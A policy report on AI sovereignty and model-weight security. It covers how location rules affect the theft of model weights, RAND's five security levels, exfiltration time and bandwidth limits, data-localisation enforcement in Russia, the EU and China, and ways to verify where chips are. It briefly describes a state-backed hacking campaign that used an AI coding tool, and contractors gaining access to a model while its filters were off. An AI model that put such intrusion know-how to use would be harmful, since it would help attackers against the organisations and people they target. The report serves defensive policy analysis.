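Allied governments responded to the June shutdown with warnings, including one from the French president, and with plans for more AI under domestic control, as in India. Much of the spending that politicians now justify by the shutdown began earlier. Britain launched the £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026, two months before the order, and had already built the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Britain as a capable state that still lost access like everyone else. Isambard-AI draws about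 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

They conclude that Britain's remaining problem is mainly diplomatic, and that countries like it should negotiate guarantees of access. Their model is the kind of assurance that governments give each other on energy and defence supplies. It would include:

- published criteria for when the producing state may restrict a model
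- consultation with allies before a restriction takes effect
- exemptions for allies
- remedies for users who lose access
- a right to buy a fallback.

They also propose that developers set up schemes to keep allied cybersecurity agencies and operators of critical infrastructure connected even when ordinary customers lose access. The exemptions of 26 June 2026 show that this is possible, though they covered only American organisations.

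Allies have something to offer in return. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a large AI campus.

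The proposal's weakest point is that people may not believe its guarantees. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Europe built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, because the United States, an ally for decades, could deny it access to GPS in a crisis. The North American trade agreement is a full treaty with three signatories and dispute procedures, yet Canada and Mexico still spent 2026 trying to find out whether it would survive. A guarantee on AI models would also have to hold in an emergency, when a government is most tempted to break it. Washington would find even a 48-hour consultation period hard to accept if officials thought a model was helping criminals break into banks.

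Guarantees could still help in less urgent cases. Published criteria would let a hospital in Lyon judge how likely it was to lose a model, and the United States would give up little by exempting allied critical infrastructure. The June order included neither published criteria nor such an exemption.

Besides guarantees, Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing states, and to keep the weights of an open model on domestic servers with enough chips to run it. They estimate that such a reserve would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told national security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control over their systems.

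Such a reserve also depends partly on other governments. In July 2026, reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open models prompted protests from American start-ups and companies including Microsoft and Nvidia. A restriction might close the websites and cloud services through which most users get these models, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states store the files themselves. Washington or Beijing would find it much harder to take back a file already on a government's own servers in Lisbon.

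## Whether location rules make weights harder to steal

Theft is a concern only for closed weights, because anyone can download open ones. It is the main reason governments give for restricting where closed weights go. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security treated every foreign copy as an added risk. More copies do give thieves more chances, but country-based rules work much better against some thieves than others.

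### Who might take the weights

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts about the theft of frontier weights. It listed 38 methods that attackers might use, ranging from stolen passwords to a military takeover of the building. For judging a location rule, four broad routes matter:

- Hackers break in over a network, from any country.
- An insider copies the file or helps someone else to do so, perhaps for money or under threat.
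- An attacker gets in through a supplier, such as a company that provides software, equipment or data centre space.
- The state where the servers stand takes the file by force or by legal order.

RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time had permanently leaked. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and a model from the French developer Mistral leaked in early 2024. In both cases, someone who had received the model legitimately seems to have passed it on, so a rule about which country held the file would probably not have prevented either leak.

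The public record contains little about theft by states. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that has found no sign of theft can't be sure nobody has a copy of its weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers they can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

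| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
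| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. A company that sells access to a model has to connect it to the internet, and RAND did not think that standard products and practices could protect a connected system from a determined and capable state. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 was enough protection against any attacker, while others thought no defence could seriously hinder the strongest states.

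RAND's overview of the levels includes no requirement to keep weights in a particular country. The closest requirement, at SL2, is that the developer consolidate its copies on a limited number of servers that it controls and monitors. Location could still make the highest level, SL5, easier to reach. RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies for that level, and American agencies could give that help far more easily at a data center in Virginia than at one in Mumbai.

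SL4 includes the US government cloud standard that the January 2025 rule required at foreign sites. The rule therefore made an American developer meet at least one SL4 measure in Mumbai but none in Virginia, although a foreign state's hackers could attack either site.

### The levels developers have reached

As far as outsiders can tell, frontier developers had reached roughly SL3 by 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, puts the industry at about that level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most laboratories were still finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, and stressed that no company states its level publicly.

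Anthropic aims to protect its weights from criminals, political hackers and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is. Its current standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

The company's report lists ten controls, but the public version removes the caveats on six of them without identifying which. Readers can therefore learn what kinds of protection exist but not how well they work.

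Anthropic recommends that AI developers guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and aim for SL4. This is a higher goal than Anthropic has reached itself. The blogger thezvi welcomed both recommendations in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Governments most want to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing weights, and present defences are weakest against them. Anthropic expects this weakness to be hard to fix, partly because developers keep adding computing power from providers whose security varies. A law that pushed developers towards new local providers could make that problem worse.

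### What a location rule can change

Suppose a state lets developers keep weights only in countries it trusts. The effect differs by route:

| Route | Effect of the rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intrusion | Very small | Hackers can attack from another continent |
| Insiders | Small to moderate | The state can vet local staff and prosecute them, but they can still take bribes |
| Suppliers | Small | Developers use much the same chips and software everywhere, though they can avoid a distrusted data centre operator |
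| Seizure by a distrusted host state | Large | Its police and soldiers can't reach the servers |
| Legal order from a distrusted host state | Large, unless that state also has power over the operator | Its courts lose their claim over the building |

AI is making it cheaper for outsiders to break into computer systems. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored campaign, detected in September 2025, in which hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company for about £65 per attempt. The same tools help defenders find flaws, but their usefulness to attackers and defenders doesn't depend on where the target keeps its servers.

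Suppliers can expose a model without exposing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to some of its models, including Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks, but nobody took the weights. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the gap the same day. Moving the weights to another country would not have prevented this, because the contractors only needed to send text to the model.

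As TikTok's case showed, a location rule's effect on insider theft depends on whether it covers access as well as storage. An engineer abroad may be able to log in to servers in Virginia while living under a government that can threaten the engineer's family. Limiting access to approved places would reduce this risk, but a spy could still get a job at one of them.

Insiders also know things that a location rule for weights does not cover. A later RAND report discusses algorithmic insights, the discoveries that make training more efficient. A developer can gather its weights on a few secure servers, but these insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation. A rival that learned them would still have to pay for a training run.

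Location matters most when the state hosting the weights is the one trying to steal them. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on its own soil. A developer can't hire enough guards to keep out an army, and its guards will probably let the police in.

But a location rule also determines which state gets that opportunity. A home state's rule can protect the weights, while a host state's rule requiring a local copy can expose them.

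Confidential computing may eventually make it less important which country hosts the weights. It uses special hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it, so a host that seized a server would find the weights much harder to extract. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on its value, but it was not ready for production use with frontier models in mid-2024. A state that holds the machine can also work for months to try to break the hardware's protections.

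### The number of sites

A simple calculation shows how extra copies can add up. Suppose that each site has a 1% chance of theft a year and that a theft at one site does not make a theft at another any more likely. The chance of at least one theft at *n* sites is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Sites | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.2% |
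| 20 | 18.2% | 63.4% |

If each site is assumed to have a 1% chance a year of having its weights stolen, a developer with twenty sites would have to reduce the risk at each one to about 0.05% to keep the total at 1% a year. Nobody has good data on the true risk per site.

Sites also differ in security. If nineteen of the twenty each had a 1% yearly risk and one badly run site had a 10% risk, the total yearly risk would rise from 18.2% to 25.6%. RAND also says that good security elsewhere does not help if a less secure copy exists.

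The calculation assumes that the risks at different sites are independent. This fits threats such as a bribed technician or a hostile police force, which affect one site each, so those risks add up across sites. But remote hackers may find one flaw in software that all twenty sites use. The risks are then not independent, the true total is lower than 18.2%, and closing nineteen sites would improve security less than the table suggests.

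It is also uncertain how many new sites a localisation law creates. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, studied data centre openings in 158 countries after governments limited transfers of personal data. Openings did not change in most countries, but in some economies about a third more data centres opened after rules as strict as the EU's took effect. Their study counts new data centres, so it would not show a developer placing a new copy of its weights in an existing one.

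A strict rule that confined weights to one country could reduce the number of copies. If it cut the sites from five to one, the yearly risk of theft in this example would fall from 4.9% to 1%. But the reduction would come from having fewer sites, so a developer could achieve it without any law by closing four of them. Either way, the developer would lose the protection against outages that the other sites gave.

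### The time a thief needs

The size of a weights file gives defenders an advantage that doesn't depend on the country. At a steady speed, sending the 2.8 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 would take:

2.8 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 2.24 × 10¹³ bits

2.24 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10 gigabits a second = 2,240 seconds, or about 37 minutes

2.24 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 100 megabits a second = 224,000 seconds, or about 2.6 days

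At the same connection speed, stealing a model's weights takes as long from a server in Virginia as from one in Mumbai. A theft that takes 37 minutes could be over before anyone on the security team has read the alert. If the hardware limits transfers to 100 megabits a second, the team has more than two days to notice and cut the connection.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them very useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Who is right probably depends on what the servers do. At about six bytes a word, 100 megabits a second is roughly two million words a second, enough for about 100,000 people to use the model at once if each receives 20 words a second. The limit would be much more disruptive for a service that generates video, or for researchers who move large files between clusters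 every day.

Anthropic's ten controls include limits on outgoing bandwidth and restrictions on where it stores data in the cloud. The two complement each other, because a bandwidth limit slows a hacker who is already inside the network but doesn't stop a person from walking out with a drive or a host government from seizing the whole server. Guards address the theft of drives, and a careful choice of country addresses seizure.

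### What research on data localisation found

American University's *Do data localization policies really improve cybersecurity outcomes?* (2026) describes a study of localisation laws for ordinary data. William Akoto, Samantha Bradshaw and Trey Herr compared countries with and without such laws and found that the laws had no discernible effect on the likelihood of a breach.

This is the result to expect from the sorting of routes, because remote attackers can reach data in any country. But comparisons between countries can miss small effects, and governments that face more attacks may be more likely to pass such laws. A lawful seizure by a host state would also not normally count as a breach, so the result provides little evidence about seizure, the route on which location matters most.

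Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, argue that strict localisation harms security by splitting a company's defences. They reviewed the 14 groups of controls in ISO 27002, a widely used international security standard, and concluded that a ban on sending personal data abroad would weaken all of them except physical security, which is already local.

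Location rules can harm security because security teams look for attackers in records of usernames, devices and logins, much of which counts as personal data in the EU. If those records can't leave India, a team in London can't see that someone who attacked the London office yesterday is trying the same thing in Pune. A company could solve this for one country by moving its whole security team there, but if India and the EU both banned transfers, no team could lawfully see all the records.

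Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* by examining the methods attackers and defenders use. They argue that localisation makes it harder for defenders to identify attackers and work out what they are doing, for example when an intruder tries to gain wider access rights.

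These arguments are convincing about the direction of the effect but not its size. The two researchers reached the count of 13 by judging each control themselves, and a control can be slightly weaker without letting an attacker in. If the overall harm were large, Akoto and his colleagues would probably have found more breaches in countries with localisation laws.

One reply from supporters of localisation is that theft was never the only concern. For example, *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) explains that France's SecNumCloud certificate for cloud services also aims to protect sensitive data from foreign laws that apply across borders. *Sovereign 2.0* accepts that local storage alone does not achieve this, because a foreign government may still have power over the provider.

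Another reply is that large markets can support good security of their own. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo partly accept this for China, which has a huge domestic market and buys few foreign security services. They doubt that small countries could do the same, since some can't support even one world-class data centre. Freestone's *The Global Fight Over Who Controls Your Data Just Escalated* (2026) defends data sovereignty rules more broadly, but relies on a survey of 286 professionals by Kiteworks, which sells data security.

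Storing data locally can also be dangerous in wartime. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) warns that localisation can give attackers more data centres to target and can cut organisations off from cloud companies with better security. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo add that a strict rule would forbid backups abroad, which a country under invasion may badly need.

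A rule for weights could avoid much of the harm to monitoring. A weights file contains no login records, so a law could restrict where the file is kept and still let security logs cross borders freely. Harm to staffing would be harder to avoid. Many companies employ security teams in several time zones so that someone is always on duty, and a rule that barred foreign staff, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic initially did, would exclude some members of those teams.

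### Open weights

Location rules cannot protect weights that a developer has published. Moonshot AI, for example, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the full weights by 27 July. For closed models, the value of preventing theft depends on how much more a thief would gain by stealing one than by downloading a rival for free.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

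| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, to the point of full control | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the table shows a slightly larger gap than a paying customer would find. This is the right comparison for a thief, who would also remove the safeguards. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from a single set of 41 tasks, and ten attempts with one success are too few to give a reliable rate.

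A criminal trying to break into a poorly defended company might manage with a free model and more attempts, but a state trying to take control of up-to-date browsers would still gain a great deal from stealing a closed model. A location rule is therefore more useful against the state, but only while closed models are more capable than free ones.

The gap between open and closed models was shrinking in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that DeepSeek's open V4-Pro was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025 open models had been six to ten months behind. AISI cautioned that the V4-Pro result did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag stayed at about five months, protecting a closed model's weights would keep its abilities scarce for about that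 long, which would still give defenders time to fix many flaws.

Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that open models from American companies were exempt from the US government's voluntary review before release. The exemption spares smaller developers some work and avoids discouraging open research. But a review would matter more for a dangerous open model than for a closed one, because a company can still correct or withdraw a closed model after release.

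Reports in July that Washington might restrict Chinese open models prompted an industry letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It argued that open models increase competition and let customers avoid depending on one supplier, but conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic said it had never advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

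Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* describes a related debate about whether developers should be allowed to publish the weights of their most advanced models. Supporters argue that publishing them lets outsiders help find security problems.

China might restrict the supply of open models before the United States does. The think tank CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options that included barring public release. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, also from CNAS, describes Beijing's draft export controls as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. If China went ahead, its frontier weights would become closed, and the arguments about theft would apply to them too. Countries that had already stored a Chinese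 model could keep using it, but it would gradually fall behind newer models.

Meyers (2026), in the Lawfare article *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open models would look like and whether a government could implement one. Before a model is released, a government can order a developer on its territory not to publish it. After release, the government can do little more than close the websites and cloud services that supply the model. A ban in one country also would not bind a developer in another.

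*Beyond the Binary* proposes a less drastic approach, in which developers would test each model's risks to decide how openly to release it. A developer might publish a model that performed poorly at hacking and keep a stronger one on its own servers. The tests would have to account for abilities that people could add through further training.

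## How well location rules have been enforced, and what they cost

A location rule can make theft harder only if companies obey it and someone can check. India's bans on new customers got three card networks to comply, but only three to four years after the deadline. By early 2023, 40 countries had 96 explicit localisation measures in force, and more than two-thirds of the measures also banned sending the data abroad (OECD, *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures*, 2023). Far fewer countries have a public record of penalties. Russia, the EU and China have the longest records outside India, and in all three it is hard to find out whether the data moved.

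### Russia: one block and many small fines

Russia's law, passed in 2014, took effect in September 2015. It required companies to store Russian users' personal data on servers in Russia and to tell the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, where those servers were. It also allowed them to keep copies abroad, so it was closer to a mirror rule than to India's rule.

Roskomnadzor made an example of LinkedIn, which had about six million members in Russia. In November 2016 a Moscow court upheld its request to block the site, without hearing evidence or making findings of fact, according to ZwillGen's *Russia Blacklists LinkedIn Over Data Localization Law* (2016). The block cut off LinkedIn's Russian users without moving any data.

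Larger platforms got fines instead. In 2019 a court fined Facebook and Twitter 3,000 roubles each, which was less than $50. Parliament then raised the range to between 1 and 6 million roubles for a first offence and up to 18 million for a repeat. The fines for four companies rose as follows:

| Company | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 3,000 | 4 million | 17 million | None |
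| Facebook | 3,000 | 4 million | 15 million | None |
| Google | None | None | 3 million | 15 million |
| WhatsApp | None | None | 4 million | 18 million |

Even after the increase, WhatsApp's fine was small for a company owned by Meta. The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Fines Apple for Breaching Data Storage Rules* (2022) values a million roubles at $17,115 that July, so the fine, the legal maximum, was about $308,000. Meta took in that much revenue every minute and a half.

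Russia also had trouble collecting the fines. Global Voices' *Russian court issues bigger fines to social media companies* (2021) reports that neither Facebook nor Twitter paid the 2020 fines, and that commentators had expected trouble because neither had a legal entity in Russia. But The Record's *WhatsApp, Facebook and Twitter fined for not storing user data inside Russia* cites Roskomnadzor as saying that Facebook did pay. Google paid its first fine on time, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Airbnb, Apple, Google, Pinterest, Twitch face fines in Russia* (2022), and then got a second one for "repeated refusal" (IAPP's *Russian court fines Google 15M rubles*). Google apparently considered the fine cheaper than moving the data.

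Roskomnadzor said in 2021 that almost 600 companies, including Apple, were storing Russians' data in the country. In May 2022 it opened a case against Apple for refusing to store the data there, and a court fined the company in July. Perhaps Apple had moved some kinds of data and not others. The regulator's list is weak evidence that any particular company complied, and Russia, unlike India, did not require an outside auditor's report. Some of the accused companies had left Russia. A lawyer for Hotels.com disputed its fine on the grounds that the company had stopped processing Russians' data that April (IAPP's *Russian court fines companies 22M rubles over data localization claims* (2022)).

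Since July 2025, a tightened Russian law has explicitly barred companies from using foreign databases when they first collect Russians' data.

### The EU: large fines, and data that mostly stayed put

EU privacy law restricts transfers of personal data but does not tell companies to store it in Europe. A company can always comply by keeping the data at home, though, so in practice the law can work like a location rule. Besides TikTok's, three cases show how it has gone:

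| Company | Complaint | Decision | Fine | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | June 2013 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Kept flowing to the United States under a new legal arrangement |
| Uber | 2020 | July 2024 | €290 million | Kept flowing under the same arrangement |
| Tele2 | August 2020 | June 2023 | 12 million kronor (about €1 million) | Stopped flowing through the tool in question |

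Meta's case grew out of Max Schrems's complaint about Facebook, which had already led to the end of two transatlantic data agreements. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a new inquiry in 2020 and announced its decision almost ten years after the complaint. The fine was the largest under EU privacy law at the time. The Irish regulator had not wanted to fine Meta, but other European regulators objected and their joint board overruled it.

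The orders that came with the fine mattered more than the money. Meta had five months to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States and six months to stop unlawfully storing the data it had already sent there. Without a new legal basis for transfers, Meta would have had to rebuild much of Facebook or withdraw it from Europe. The Data Privacy Framework provided that basis two months after the decision, and Meta adopted it and kept the data in the United States.

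Uber's case ended similarly. French drivers complained that the company was sending their licences, location data and payment details to its American headquarters. The Dutch regulator found that Uber had done this for more than two years without a valid safeguard. By the time of the decision, Uber had joined the new framework too.

A data flow clearly ended in only the smallest of the three cases. Sweden's regulator found that Tele2, a telecoms company, had sent website visitors' data to the United States through Google Analytics, a tool that measures web traffic. Tele2 had recently dropped the tool, and the regulator ordered three other companies to stop using it. Anyone could check whether the companies had stopped, because a web browser can show which servers a page contacts. Outsiders cannot check Facebook's internal databases or an AI company's weights in this way.

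European regulators have therefore shown that they can punish large companies, which Russia hardly managed to do, but not that they can make one bring its data back.

### China: a strict rule that the government loosened

In 2011, China's central bank told banks to store, process and analyse in China the personal financial information they collected there. Article 37 of the 2017 Cybersecurity Law extended the idea to operators of critical infrastructure. It requires them to store "important data" in China, as the OECD describes, and to pass a government security assessment before sending such data abroad. For years, companies could not be sure which data counted as important.

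In one large, well-documented transfer of data into China, Apple told its Chinese customers in January 2018 that a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government would run their iCloud accounts from the end of February. Apple also moved the accounts' encryption keys to China, so Chinese police who wanted a customer's photos no longer had to go through an American court. The location of the encryption keys may also matter more than the location of the file for model weights.

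China relaxed its rules on sending data abroad in March 2024, after foreign companies had complained and foreign investment had fallen. Companies no longer have to treat data as "important" unless a regulator has told them it is or published a notice saying so. The new rules also exempted personal data needed for activities such as cross-border shopping, payments and hotel bookings, and let a company send non-sensitive personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without an assessment. In April 2025 the central bank and five other agencies issued guidance on which financial data could leave the country.

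The cyberspace regulator reported that it had completed 298 assessments by March 2025. Of these, 44 involved important data, and seven of the 44 failed. So the government approves most of the requests it gets. But the figures leave out data that companies sent without asking, and a company that fears a refusal has a reason not to ask.

### Four ways to check a location

Regulators have mostly relied on what companies told them. There are better methods, and a few of them are new.

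Auditors can visit a site, look at the servers and compare the company's records with what they find. India's rule depended on such audits. They have the same limits for weights, because auditors see only disclosed sites, and only on the day of the visit.

**Cloud region settings** let a customer choose where a provider runs a model. *Beyond Training*, which compares what four large providers had documented by May 2026, finds the following:

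- Anthropic lets customers who use it directly choose between the United States and "global". A customer who wants Germany has to go through a cloud company that offers the model there.
- OpenAI lets eligible customers set a region for new projects and charges extra for this on models released since March 2026.
- Google has regional endpoints, limits on traffic leaving a customer's network perimeter, and encryption keys that the customer manages.
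- Amazon sells access region by region, but also has profiles that spread requests across several regions, so a customer that needs one country has to choose its settings carefully.

**Logs** record what happened to each request. Google, for example, can write them to a database that the customer owns. *Beyond Training* says these records show where a provider admitted and routed a request, but not which hardware ran it. The paper rates region settings and logs as ready for use now, but judges that none of its 20 methods works adequately against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed exactly on five and differed slightly on the other two.

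All of this was built for customers who worry about their own data. If the provider is honest, a German hospital that picks Frankfurt learns that its questions went there, but not how many other places hold the model's weights.

**Chips that report where they are** depend least on the provider's honesty. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds gives a maximum distance:

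10 milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200 kilometres = 1,000 kilometres

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Delaying the reply only makes a chip seem farther away, so a smuggler would have to extract its key to make it seem nearer. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has been moved, since an ordinary network fault can cause one.

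Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways to check where AI chips are, including video inspections, inspections by mail and inventory software. They found that only in-person visits and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The researchers still recommend visits as a follow-up, and they acknowledge that timed signals have serious limitations.

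### The Chip Security Act

American law does not yet require any way of checking whether exported AI chips have reached a forbidden country. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July its supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Tech*, 2026). Negotiators were still working on the bill in mid-November and expected a final text in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

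The department could choose among inspections, timed signals, company certificates and other methods. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would accept certificates only from American-headquartered companies that keep continuous, secure control of the chips. That condition is reasonable, but a certificate would still be only the company's own statement.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise ones, so an operator could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The deadlines are also long. The department would have a year to bring in basic checks, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years from enactment to assess stronger checks, and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law this December, the stronger checks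 might not arrive until the end of 2030.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to reporters. In December 2025 it had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

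A more lasting objection is that knowing where a chip is reveals little about how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company's customers or belong to a cluster controlled by a middleman with ties to China.

| Check | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's visit | The file was on these servers that day | Undisclosed sites and later changes |
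| Cloud region setting | The provider promised to run the model in this region | Whether it did |
| Logs | Where the provider recorded sending each request | Which machine answered, and whether anyone edited the log |
| Timed signal from a chip | This chip is within a certain distance | What the chip is running, and for whom |

None of these checks shows that no other copy exists, because each examines a particular place or machine. A state worried about theft needs assurance about all of them. Hardware that proves which program it is running would help with part of this, since an inspector could confirm that a particular copy was running on a particular chip in Frankfurt. It would not detect a copy on a drive in someone's bag. *Beyond Training* expects such proofs for commercial models within two or three years, since the hardware exists and providers have yet to build it into their model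 services.

### What companies say localisation costs

The best-known cost estimates come from a 2022 survey by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, which 85 companies in 32 countries completed. On average, they expected their data management costs to rise by 16% if they had to keep a local copy of their data, and by 55% if they were also banned from transferring it abroad.

The second figure is shakier than it looks. About 8% of the companies said that the stricter rule would stop them from operating internationally, and the researchers counted an answer of that kind as a cost increase of 500%:

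8% × 500% = 40 percentage points

This leaves 15 points for the other 92% of companies, an average of about 16% each, the same as for a plain local copy. Companies that expected to stay apparently saw little difference between the two rules. Nearly all of the gap comes from about seven companies that expected to leave and the figure the researchers assigned to them. The survey is therefore better evidence that strict rules drive some companies out than that they triple costs for the rest.

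The sample was also lopsided. Large companies made up 75% of it, and 25 of the answers came from Japan. The OECD treats the results as a starting point for further work. The companies estimated costs without having to show their accounts, and most had an interest in fewer restrictions.

In 2023 the OECD interviewed 11 companies, mostly based in rich countries, about payments, cloud computing and air travel. The payment companies said that server space was cheap, but that each extra site needed its own security and staff, so even a mirror rule could be expensive. They would pay to stay in a large market, perhaps raising prices or offering fewer services, but might stop investing in a small market or leave it. The OECD also cites an estimate by the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, that a strict rule could cause a "50% loss in fraud modelling". Mastercard never gave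 such an estimate in India, but this one comes from an industry that wanted the rules removed.

*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD/WTO, 2025) gives much larger figures. It projects that world GDP would fall by 4.5% and exports by 8.5% if every economy closed itself to data flows. No government has proposed this, and the scenario restricts data flows in general while leaving localisation rules unchanged, so it doesn't show what a rule like India's costs. In the same simulations, removing all regulation of data flows also lowers GDP, because customers trust companies less.

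Some regulators avoid most of the cost of location rules by requiring access to data instead of local storage. The OECD counted 12 such measures by 2022, mostly in its member countries. Brazil's central bank lets financial institutions use foreign cloud services if it has an agreement to exchange information with the foreign supervisor, and if the institution names the countries in advance and has a plan for losing the service. Ukraine had a stricter rule, which required public bodies to keep data on servers inside the country. The government suspended it within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022 so that it could move its registers to safety abroad.

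### Do the rules bring data centres?

Many governments hope that localisation will at least bring investment. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested this with data centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. During that time 71 of the countries adopted laws on personal data transfers at least as strict as the EU's. The researchers compared openings before and after each law with openings in countries that had not yet passed one:

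| Group | Extra openings a year | Change from before | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 158 countries | 0.68 | 21% | 0.97 |
| Economies focused on selling to consumers | 1.33 | 33% | 0.66 |
| Richer half of countries | 1.05 | 22% | 0.58 |

Researchers usually treat an estimate as more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error. Only the estimate for the consumer-focused group meets that threshold, and only just, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than two and a half extra centres a year. There was no measurable increase in poorer countries.

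The design has some strengths. Data centre openings were not already rising faster in the countries that later passed laws. The number of cryptocurrency mines, which handle almost no personal data, did not increase after the laws passed, so a general boom in server buildings is a less likely explanation. Neighbouring countries did not lose data centres.

But the study covers economy-wide privacy laws, which are milder than India's payment rule. It leaves out rules for a single industry, so it classes India among the least restrictive countries. It also counts buildings, and a new building is not necessarily a gain. In the researchers' model, strict rules can raise the price of computing so much that companies use less of it overall, even while more of it happens within the country. Investment also responded more where electricity was cheap, and a privacy law can't change electricity prices.

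### The costs that would carry over to AI

Some of these burdens would barely apply to model weights. A weights file is the same everywhere, so a developer would not have to sort records by country or lose fraud data. Storing the file would cost almost nothing.

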